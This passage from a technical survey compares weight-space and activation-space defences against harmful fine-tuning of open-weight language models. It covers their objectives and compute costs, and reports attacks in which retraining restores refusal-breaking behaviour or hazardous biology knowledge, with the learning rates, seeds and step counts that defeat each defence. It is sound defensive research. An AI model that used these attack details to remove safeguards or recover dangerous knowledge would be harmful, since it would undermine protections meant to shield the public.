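∇f(θ) + λ[∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ − α∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖)].

Like TAR, Booster treats the simulated step as a constant, but this matters less for Booster. Its step always has length α, so changing the weights can change only the step's direction, and a small turn away from the steepest direction hardly affects how far the loss falls.

The error can be small, as in the two-weight network. If the network's loss stands for the harmful loss and α is 0.1, the exact gradient of the bracket at u = 1 and w = 2 is about (0.515, 0.381), and Booster's version is (0.519, 0.379). However, the penalty is meant to shrink ∇h, and the approximation gets worse as ∇h shrinks because the direction of a short gradient changes more easily.

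The main tests again simulated a fine-tuning service, with Llama-2-7B, λ = 5 and α = 0.1. After training on 1,000 film-review examples, 10% of them harmful, the model gave 8.3% harmful answers with Booster, 28.3% with Vaccine and 33.7% with ordinary refusal training. Under the same attack, Booster reduced harmful answers from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B. It helped much less when the user's task was following general instructions, reducing harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

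Booster needs only a small number of harmful examples for its simulated step. With 50 examples, 5.1% of the model's answers were harmful after the attack, compared with 54.0% with 20 examples. In tests with a smaller safety dataset, combining Booster with Vaccine lowered the share of harmful answers by another 3.9 percentage points on average.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply the worst-case form to dangerous knowledge. They adapt sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Let ℓ_f be a forget loss, which is low when the model has lost the knowledge, and ℓᵣ a retain loss on ordinary text. The objective is

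min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)] + λℓᵣ(θ).

Here δ stands for an attacker's attempt to undo the unlearning. Fan and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand the worst small change to its inputs.

In each update, the developer computes the gradient of ℓ_f, moves the weights a distance ρ along it, and computes the gradient again at the shifted point. The developer then returns to the original weights and applies this second gradient together with the retain gradient. As in SEAM's estimate, the second gradient contains a Hessian-vector product, here ρHv, where H is the Hessian of ℓ_f and v is the first gradient scaled to length 1. This term is the gradient of ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖, so the method also penalises steepness without computing a Hessian.

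Fan and colleagues unlearned biological knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then retrained the model on a few of the forgotten texts. They combined SAM with three unlearning methods: RMU, NPO (which treats hazardous text as answers to avoid) and GradDiff (which raises the loss on that text directly). The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, with ρ = 0.01 for SAM.

| Method | Before attack | 20 texts, 1 epoch | 20 texts, 3 epochs | 60 texts, 1 epoch | MMLU before attack |
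|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO with random noise | 26 | 35 | 58 | 59 | 41 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 42 |
| GradDiff | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 | 46 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 |

SAM considerably slowed relearning when added to NPO and GradDiff. It helped RMU little, and Fan and colleagues think this is because RMU trains only three layers while the attacker can train them all. Applying the weight changes to layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7 made RMU more resistant. NPO and GradDiff also removed far more general knowledge than RMU did, with or without SAM. Even with the best combination, accuracy rose from 26% to 55% after one pass over 60 texts.

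### Antibody

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a flatness argument to derive almost the same penalty as Booster's. If the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights, harmful examples produce small gradients, so harmless examples dominate the early updates when a user trains on a mix of the two. The paper defines sharpness as the largest drop in harmful loss within a distance ρ of the weights and estimates it with one normalised step. If the coefficient λ on this term is constant, the update is the same as Booster's.

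Antibody adjusts λ at every step. Let s be the dot product of the sharpness gradient and the safety gradient, divided by the squared length of the sharpness gradient. Then

λ = max(0, 5 − s).

When the two gradients are at right angles, λ is 5, Booster's default. λ falls to 3 if the safety update already reduces sharpness (s = 2) and rises to 7 if it increases sharpness (s = −2). Antibody also trains the model to refuse after one simulated harmful step.

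The second stage of Antibody runs during the user's fine-tuning. It weights each example based on the probability the model assigns to the submitted answer compared with a refusal, so harmful answers should have little influence on training. Since the provider has to run the training, this stage cannot protect open weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that some harmful examples in earlier tests appeared in more than one of the defence, attack and evaluation sets. They built separate sets and repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on four tasks.

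| Method | Reviews | News | Mathematics | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 | 39.5 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 | 39.7 | 23.6 | 55.9 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 36.9 |
| Antibody, both stages | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24.2 |

Vaccine did worse than ordinary refusal training on three of the four tasks, as it did in the PATCHER comparison. Booster kept its advantage when the data changed.

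Most of Antibody's lead depends on the provider weighting the user's examples. On mathematics, the flatness penalty alone gave 13.0% harmful answers, more than Booster's 9.1%. Adding the weighting lowered the rate to 4.4%, and adding the refusal term as well lowered it to 1.2%. Developers of open-weight models can use the refusal term, but this test added it only on top of the provider's weighting.

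### Outside the radius

None of these objectives constrains the model beyond its radius. Suppose that, along the attacker's path, the harmful loss has a slope of 0.01 for the first 0.1 units and a slope of 1 after that. With α = 0.1, Booster's penalty measures a drop of only 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes 100 steps to cover the first 0.1 units, and then each step lowers the loss by 0.1. The penalty would be the same if the slope beyond 0.1 units were 0 or 100.

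Real attacks quickly move the weights outside such a radius. The first step of AdamW typically changes each weight by about the learning rate. If an attacker trains all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at a rate of 10⁻⁵, that step covers a distance of about 0.84, or 84 times the ρ of 0.01 in sharpness-aware unlearning. The resistance that Fan and colleagues measured may therefore depend more on how the loss happens to behave outside the radius than on the constraint itself.

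Developers cannot simply choose a larger radius, because the straight-line approximation breaks down and the model suffers:

- Raising Booster's α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased harmful answers after the attack from 8.3% to 72.4%, far above the 31.8% without the penalty.
- Raising Vaccine's ρ from 5 to 10 lowered harmful answers by two percentage points and accuracy on the user's task by almost four.
- When Fan and colleagues made a model forget the Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the text it could recite after relearning, but its score on knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 35.5% to 23.9%.

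PATCHER simulates long attacks with no fixed radius. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* presents this as a better match for attackers who train all the weights.

In Booster's own tests, protection faded as the attacker trained on more data. With 10% of the fine-tuning data harmful, 3.8% of the model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning on 500 examples, 20.1% after 1,500 and 50.9% after 2,500.

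## The cost of each defence on one scale

A Booster update takes three gradient evaluations, while a TAR update takes 81. The table below gives these counts for ten defences. A dagger marks a figure derived from the algorithm or from other reported figures, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Defence | Gradient evaluations per update | Updates | Total gradient evaluations | Extra memory | Hardware and time |
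|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 81† | 750 | 60,750† | At least four arrays the size of the model† | Eight 80 GB A100s |
| PATCHER | 2.3† | 15,000† | 34,500† | 9 GB† | 2.25 hours |
| SEAM | 6† | 500 | 3,000† | At least two stored gradients† | – |
| BECON | 4.5† | 6,220† | 28,000† | Stored gradients† | 5.7 hours on an A100, H100 or H200 |
| SpecDef | 0† | One edit | 0† | Added layers, which stay in the model | Under 15 seconds |
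| Booster | 3† | 15,000 | 45,000† | 19 GB† | 3.32 hours |
| RepNoise | 2† | One pass over 10,000 pairs | – | Activations from every layer | 2.6 hours |
| RMU | 2† | 250 | 500† | Frozen copy of the original model† | – |
| Representation Rerouting | 2† | 150 | 300† | Adapters† | 16 and 45 minutes |
| Vaccine | 2† | 15,000 | 30,000† | 0.5 GB† | 1.33 hours |

Some of these figures come from later comparisons. The number of RMU updates is from Tamirisa and colleagues. The time for RepNoise is from Nguyen and colleagues, whose training schedule may differ from the single pass in the table. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives the times for PATCHER, Booster and Vaccine, and the number of updates for Booster and Vaccine. The rerouting times are from Sondej and Yang's tests and include evaluation.

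Two of the counts are not whole numbers. PATCHER uses two gradient evaluations per update and spreads each 300-step attack over 1,000 updates. BECON makes nine passes per update, but six of them cover only a quarter of the batch.

Batch sizes also differ. TAR processes about 3.9 million texts in total at 64 per batch, BECON about 450,000 at 16 per batch, and PATCHER about 138,000 at 4 per batch. The counts exclude forward passes through a frozen original model, which TAR, RMU and Representation Rerouting need for their retain terms. Each of these passes takes about a third as much compute as a gradient evaluation.

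### Where TAR's computation goes

TAR's 750 rounds of 64 attack steps require 48,000 gradient evaluations. If the developer measures the tamper-resistance loss after every fourth step, that adds 16 evaluations per round, or 12,000 in all. The retain loss adds one per round, for a total of 60,750. This total excludes the Random Mapping stage that comes first.

Measuring the loss every 4 steps during a single 64-step attack takes 64 attack steps per round, instead of the 544 needed to run sixteen separate attacks of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps.

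Memory is a bigger obstacle than computation. At two bytes per number, an array the size of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. During a simulated attack, the developer must store the current weights, the starting weights, the attacker's gradient, the accumulated tamper-resistance gradient and the two running averages that AdamW keeps. These six arrays take up 96 GB before any activations, more than one 80 GB A100 can hold.

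Tamirisa and colleagues take three main measures to fit the training onto eight A100s:

- They split the weights, gradients and optimiser data across the processors.
- They move the defender's optimiser data to ordinary memory before each attack, because every attack needs a fresh optimiser of its own.
- They add each tamper-resistance gradient to a running total as soon as they have computed it. Averaging the losses first would mean keeping the intermediate results of every forward pass in memory at once.

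TAR's first-order approximation also saves more memory than computation. The exact gradient would need 64 Hessian-vector products per round. If each takes two to four times as long as a gradient, as in the benchmark described earlier, total computation would be 2.6 to 4.2 times what it is with the approximation. The developer would also have to store about a terabyte of intermediate weights.

### TAR compared with pretraining

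A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

Tamirisa and colleagues limited some of their biology texts to 256 tokens. If every text had that length, a batch of 64 would contain 16,384 tokens, and 60,750 gradient evaluations would process about 1 billion tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this comes to

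6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.0 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

TAR therefore uses about 1/15,000 as much computation as pretraining. With 2,048-token texts, the fraction would be about 1/1,900. The number of parameters cancels out, so a larger model trained on the same numbers of tokens would give the same ratio.

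Tamirisa and colleagues do not report a training time. Eight A100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 13 hours.

TAR needs a lot of compute compared with other safety training, but not compared with building the model. It takes about 120 times as many gradient evaluations as RMU, and a research group without a large server may be unable to run it. The PATCHER paper reports repeated out-of-memory failures when training TAR on Llama-3-8B, so it tests the released checkpoint instead.

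A company that can pretrain such a model has enough computation to run much longer simulated attacks. With 5,000 steps per attack, TAR would still use only about 0.5% of the computation of pretraining. This estimate doesn't show whether the training would work with attacks that long.

### What PATCHER saves by reusing attacks

The PATCHER paper reports times and memory for five methods. It does not name the model measured, but the model was probably Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was used in the main tests. The second column compares each method's gradient evaluations with those of ordinary refusal training, which used one per update for 15,000 updates.

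| Method | Relative gradient evaluations† | Hours | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1 | 1.00 | 35.03 |
| Vaccine | 2 | 1.33 | 35.50 |
| PATCHER | 2.3 | 2.25 | 44.05 |
| TAR, 250 updates | 1.4 | 2.50 | 70.57 |
| Booster | 3 | 3.32 | 54.25 |

The counts predict the times for PATCHER and Booster well. Vaccine was faster than its count predicts, partly because its first pass needs gradients for the activations but not for the weights. TAR was slower than its count predicts. Each measurement of its refusal loss involves two answers, and the developer has to set up a new optimiser and restore the weights in every round.

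Without reuse, PATCHER would need a new 300-step attack for each of its 15,000 updates. That would take about 4.5 million gradient evaluations, 131 times the 34,500 needed with reuse. At the measured speed, training would take about 295 hours instead of 2.25.

A developer can trade some of this saving for more protection. Running a new attack every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 would raise the total to 52,500 gradient evaluations. In the PATCHER paper's tests, this change lowered the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 18.2% to 8.8%.

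The parallel version cut the training time to 1.55 hours but raised total memory use to 90.97 GB.

### Are activation-space methods cheaper?

Researchers often regard activation-space defences as needing less compute than weight-space defences, and the number of gradient evaluations per update partly supports this. All four activation-space methods in the first table use two, while the weight-space methods other than SpecDef use between 2.3 and 81.

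The number of updates affects a defence's total compute more than the compute per update does. Vaccine and Representation Rerouting use about the same compute per update, but Vaccine uses 100 times as much in total. SEAM, a weight-space method that estimates Hessian-vector products, needs a tenth as many gradient evaluations as Vaccine.

Nguyen and colleagues measured methods from both families on Llama-2-7B, training LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. The last row shows their adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' condition-number method.

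| Method | Family | Hours | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Activation-space | 2.6 | 87.13 |
| TAR | Weight-space | 2.7 | 78.07 |
| BECON | Weight-space | 5.7 | 59.96 |
| Adapted condition-number method | Weight-space | 1.53 | 79.53 |

RepNoise took almost as long as TAR and needed the most memory of the four. Nguyen and colleagues explain that RepNoise and TAR keep activations in memory to compute their losses. BECON keeps a single copy of the model and uses stored gradients to undo each temporary shift of the weights, which takes longer but saves memory.

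The times are only a rough guide. RepNoise and TAR used batches of 10 texts, and BECON used batches of 16. Nguyen and colleagues list three types of processor without saying which one ran each method. RepNoise used 87 GB of memory, which would not fit on an 80 GB card, so that run probably used an H200, which is faster than an A100.

The clearest counterexample is SpecDef, a weight-space method that Rosati and colleagues applied to a 20-billion-parameter model in only seconds. RMU and Representation Rerouting also take little compute, but this is because they run for only a few hundred updates.

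### Tuning and testing

Developers usually train a defence more than once. The PATCHER paper tried eight settings for Vaccine and 16 for Booster in its comparison. If every run took as long as the final one, the search would have taken about 11 hours for Vaccine and 53 for Booster, excluding any test attacks.

Testing a defence can take more than half as much computation as training it. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on their biosecurity model, repeating each 500-step attack with three random seeds. This took 39,000 gradient evaluations, nearly two-thirds of the number used to train the defence.

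SpecDef's speed is also misleading, because Rosati and colleagues recommend choosing the multiplier and the layers by running trial attacks at many learning rates. Their main relearning test on Llama took 105 runs (seven multipliers, five learning rates and three seeds), although most ended within a few dozen steps.

Mistakes in the data can force the developer to repeat the training. Tamirisa and colleagues found a significant amount of hazardous material in their supposedly harmless training data. It had left the models open to attacks through prompts, so the team cleaned the data and trained new models.

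Tuning can also fail completely. The same team adapted SOPHON, a defence for image models, to Llama-3-8B. Despite extensive tuning, the resulting biosecurity model answered only 27.2% of general knowledge questions correctly, barely better than guessing.

### Lost ability and slower inference

For a large developer, lost ability can matter far more than the compute used to train the defence. TAR's biosecurity model scored 12.6 percentage points lower on general knowledge, which the developer had used 7.2 × 10²³ operations of pretraining to build. Tamirisa and colleagues gave their refusal model 100 extra steps of ordinary fine-tuning to recover some ability, but its conversation score was still well below the original model's.

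Most of these defences do not slow the released model, because they change the values of the weights but not their number. An adapter need not slow the model either if it is merged into the original weights before release, as Nguyen and colleagues do with BECON's adapter.

SpecDef is the exception. For each weight matrix it changes, it adds a layer with m² weights, where m is the matrix's number of outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, m ranges from 1,024 for some attention matrices to 14,336 for the largest MLP matrices. Changing five matrices therefore adds between about 5 million and 1 billion weights, or 0.07% to 13% of the model.

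Each of these weights adds about two operations per token whenever a user runs the model. After about 23 billion tokens, which a popular model could process quickly, 1 billion extra weights would have added more computation than training TAR took. Changing every layer of SmolLM2-360M would multiply the computation per token by roughly 2.4.

### What the attacker spends in return

A 500-step attack on a TAR model needs less than 1% as many gradient evaluations as training the defence. On the same eight A100s and under the same assumptions, it would take six to seven minutes.

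Rosati and colleagues measured how many steps an attacker needed to pass 60% on WMDP's biology questions. At the attacker's best learning rate, this took an average of 66 steps for TAR, 23 for RMU and 10 for the undefended Llama model. If the defended models were trained on the schedules in the first table, training used about 1,100 gradient evaluations per step of delay for TAR and about 40 for RMU.

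The developer does the computation for a defence only once, however many people attack the model. But if one attacker publishes the retrained weights, nobody else has to repeat the attack.

Against SpecDef, an attacker who does not recognise the added layers may also have to pay for training a larger model.

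## How both families fared under the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from the defences' designers, who usually chose the attacks as well. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues that compares such results with outside tests. Designers often report that a defence holds for thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best resistance outside teams have measured is several hundred steps.

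### Changing the seed, the trainer or the data

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the designers' own attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models, with small changes to the set-up.

RepNoise's original test code fed the attacker's data to the model in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack.

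They then replaced the custom training code with a standard trainer from the company Hugging Face. With this trainer, the RepNoise model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The original code may have weakened the attack by training on the questions and on padding (filler that makes the texts in a batch equally long) as well as on the harmful answers.

In the original data, 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in the sets used for the defence and the attack, so Qi and colleagues built new attack and test sets that shared no examples with each other or with the defence's training data. They again found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one.

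Researchers repeated three attacks on TAR's biosecurity model with five random seeds each. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. With new seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's accuracy of about 70%.

Qi and colleagues found that in the failed runs, the attacker's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that these steps damage the model so badly that it cannot relearn the material. When they changed the learning-rate schedule to prevent the jump, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. If they are right, TAR works partly as SpecDef does, by making training unstable at ordinary settings.

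By their estimates, the attacks on TAR took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is roughly 1% to 5% of the computation estimated earlier for training the defence.

Harmless training data could also undo both defences. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Training the TAR model only on text covering knowledge that the defence was meant to preserve largely restored its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. That text did not contain the hazardous facts, so the model must still have contained much of that knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that training on economics barely changed the score, so not all harmless data has this effect.

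### How TAR's designers responded

The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released had a weakness that could be exploited without any further training. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was close to guessing in the standard test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned their training data and released a second model, which no longer had this weakness. At their request, Qi and colleagues used the second model for most of their tests, including the repeated attacks described above.

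Qi and colleagues also found that a software library could override the random order of the attacker's data in TAR's test code. Tamirisa and colleagues corrected their results for long attacks. An early version of their paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the main tests in the later version last 500 steps.

The second model had lost more general ability than its MMLU score suggested. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results as percentages. In the last two rows, a higher figure means the model complied with more harmful requests.

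| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The TAR model often wrote nonsense, even in answer to questions such as "What is microbiology?" Much of this damage did not show up in its MMLU score because MMLU only requires the model to choose among four letters.

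### Steps needed to recover hazardous knowledge

In the SpecDef paper, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences by counting the training steps an attacker needed to restore hazardous knowledge. The attacker trained all of the model's weights on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested the model on 255 others. Each run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model collapsed, or after 510 steps.

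The table gives the number of steps, averaged over three runs, at three of the five learning rates. "510+" means that no run reached 60%. GradDiff and NPO are the unlearning methods that Fan and colleagues combined with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

| Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Steps at 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
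| Representation Rerouting | 25.1 | 300 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 510+ | 30 | 33 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 510+ | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2 | 510+ | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5 | 510+ | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 510+ | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | 510+ | 70 | 50 |
| Pretrained on filtered data | 40.8 | – | 510+ | 126 |

How well the defences worked depended on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. At the lowest rate, most of them seem to work, and TAR did best, with an accuracy of only 30.7% after 510 steps. At 10⁻⁵, the three activation-space methods (Representation Rerouting, RepNoise and RMU) added at most ten steps to the attack, while TAR added 46. With six questions per step, the attacker needed about 400 questions to overcome TAR.

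GradDiff, which raises the loss on hazardous text, lasted about as long as TAR at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, although its training includes no simulated attacks. Adding SAM to NPO made it last only three steps longer at that rate and 17 steps longer at 3 × 10⁻⁵, where the results varied widely between runs.

Small differences in the table mean little. Rosati and colleagues measured progress every ten steps, so an average of 23 steps differs from an average of 30 by one measurement in two of the three runs. They also used models released by other researchers, and these may differ in base model and training data.

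The 60% threshold is higher than the undefended model's starting accuracy of 48.2%. Some of the attacker's steps therefore taught the model new material, or how to answer this kind of question, rather than restoring what the defence had removed.

### Filtering the pretraining data

The model that resisted the attacks longest in this comparison came from *Deep Ignorance*. Its developers removed hazardous biology text from the pretraining data, so the model never learned most of that material. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, its accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, nearly twice as many as TAR took.

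The result at 3 × 10⁻⁵ is a fairer comparison than the one at 10⁻⁵, because 10⁻⁵ is the lowest learning rate at which an unfiltered version of the same model learns effectively, whereas Llama learns well at that rate. The comparison does not include step counts for the unfiltered version, so it cannot separate the effect of filtering from that of a different base model.

Filtering training data changes what the model learns, so it belongs to neither family of defences. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge the model already has, and Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning can often recover it. If a fact was never in the training data, the weights do not depend on whether it is true, which meets Deeb and Roger's standard for real removal. The attacker then has to find the hazardous material and teach it to the model.

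The developer has to decide to filter before pretraining begins, because applying the method to an existing model would mean pretraining it again, which would take thousands of times as much computation as TAR. Filtering also protects only against misuse that depends on specific knowledge. It does not stop an attacker from training a model to comply with harmful requests that need only ordinary knowledge, such as writing abusive messages.

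### Longer attacks on six defences

Running an attack for longer takes an attacker less effort than searching for better settings. Zloczower and colleagues argue that current defences are likely to fail against longer attacks because of how the defences' objectives represent the attacker. They reduce fifteen defences to four loss templates, shown below. L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, L_c is the capability loss and L_h is the harmful loss.

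| Template | Objective | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stay safe under the worst change δ in a bounded set | max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ) | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
| Remove harmful information from the activations | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ) | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Penalise the result θ′ of a simulated attack | L_align(θ) + λR(θ′) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
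| Tie harmful training to a loss of ability | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

This section introduces four of these defences. VAA gives more weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily during harmful fine-tuning. AntiDote trains against harmful adapters generated by a second network. LoX strengthens the main directions in which safety training moved the weights. It fits the first template only loosely because it involves no further training. KT-IPA combines two templates.

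Each template covers only part of what an attacker can do, as do Booster's radius and TAR's simulated attacks. The second and fourth templates depend on activations or gradients that the developer shaped before release. None of the objectives maintains the protection once further training has moved the weights. The protection might still survive, so Zloczower and colleagues tested whether it does.

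The 72 runs covered every combination of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD), four models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B) and three attack learning rates. In each run, the attacker trained LoRA adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. The grading model StrongREJECT then scored answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

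All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they were at release. The average increase was 0.372, and increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model reached 0.528.

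VAA on Zephyr was the main exception. The model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate, but the defence had already lowered its accuracy on general ability questions from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack. VAA did not protect the other models in the same way. On Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. That is roughly the level of guessing, so the attacker did not end up with a useful model.

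CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of collapse, but on Zephyr it caused only a moderate loss of accuracy, from 57.4% to 50.1% at the highest learning rate, while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. The Llama-2 model protected by Vaccine became both more harmful and more capable during the attack.

Each run used a single seed. None of the six defences follows the second template. Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt sharpness-aware unlearning, which was designed to remove biological knowledge, to preserve refusals instead, so its results are weak evidence of how well it keeps that knowledge removed under attack.

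### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every model against the same attacks, with each attack tuned to the model. The nine attacks are six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning and one that changes activations while the model runs. For each model and attack, an automated search tries 40 settings and keeps the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. The attacked model must retain at least 90% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a collapsed model does not count as a success for the attacker.

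They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the designers of the defences had released:

- TAR
- Representation Rerouting
- CRL, which extends Representation Rerouting by training the model to separate harmful from harmless activations
- LAT, which trains the model under harmful changes to its activations
- ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training

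For every model, at least one attack reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, the clearest improvement among the defended versions. However, before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, against 45% for the undefended model. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so TAR's lower score may partly reflect a less capable model.

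The model defended with CRL kept its general ability but scored 0.87 in the worst case, almost the same as with no defence. CRL did help against accidental damage, lowering the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves on three models, with the designers' default settings. TAR again did slightly better than the others on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, lowering the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy on the Llama models to 7–9%, but their average scores after malicious attacks were at least 0.70.

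The results for Booster and CRL show no clear advantage for either family. In work published in 2026, Kuo and colleagues, among others, also bypassed defences of this kind without fine-tuning.

### Why the rankings disagree

TAR lasted longer than RepNoise when the attacker wanted to recover hazardous knowledge, but RepNoise lasted longer when the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues tested the second kind of attack by training the model on BeaverTails until more than 60% of its answers were harmful, and the table shows the average number of steps this took.

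| Learning rate | Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | TAR | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 | 103 | 216 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 | 76 | 130 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 46 | 63 |

RepNoise also held up better than TAR through most of BECON's sweep, which used harmful requests too. This is probably because RepNoise was trained on BeaverTails, the dataset the attacker used here, while TAR's best results were for hazardous knowledge. The base model may also matter, since the released RepNoise model is a version of Llama-2-7B-chat, not Llama-3.1.

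The length of the attack explains why RepNoise can come first in this table and still give no protection in Qi and colleagues' tests. Their shortest attack with harmful data used 1,000 examples in batches of four, or 250 steps. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, Rosati and colleagues needed 63 steps to overcome RepNoise. A defence that delays an attack by 20 or 30 steps looks useful when researchers count steps, but its effect can disappear when they measure harmfulness at the end of a longer attack.

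TAR's results differ between the two papers largely because the attackers trained on different data. In the TAR paper's tests, accuracy on the biology questions averaged 35.2% after 500 steps, but in Rosati and colleagues' test it passed 60% after 66. Their attacker trained on questions from the same benchmark as the test, whereas most of the attacks in the TAR paper used biology texts. Training on similar questions probably raises a multiple-choice score faster, but the resulting score may be weaker evidence of whether the model could help someone with a real project.

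The settings of the defence matter as well, and TAR's last place in PATCHER's main comparison may partly reflect an unusually large tamper-resistance weight.

Hossain and colleagues varied both attack strength and defence settings in one study. Tuning Booster on Qwen3-8B against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, lowered its score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tested, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

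## What has been proved about training after release

A defence applied before release gives the released model some property. BECON and Booster make the harmful gradient small, SEAM makes it oppose the benign gradient, and RepNoise makes the activations on harmful text resemble noise. The attacker's first training step changes the weights, so the property protects the model only while it survives further training.

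If the harmful loss is convex, gradient descent at a stable learning rate never lengthens the gradient, so a model released on a plateau, where the gradient is small, stays on one. The losses of language models are not convex, and on a non-convex loss a small gradient can grow exponentially. For example, the loss −x²/2 curves downwards, and its gradient at x = 0.01 has length 0.01. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, x grows as 0.01eᵗ, where t is training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). The gradient therefore reaches length 1 at t ≈ 4.6. Starting with a gradient ten times smaller only delays this to t ≈ 6.9.

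### Alignment collapse

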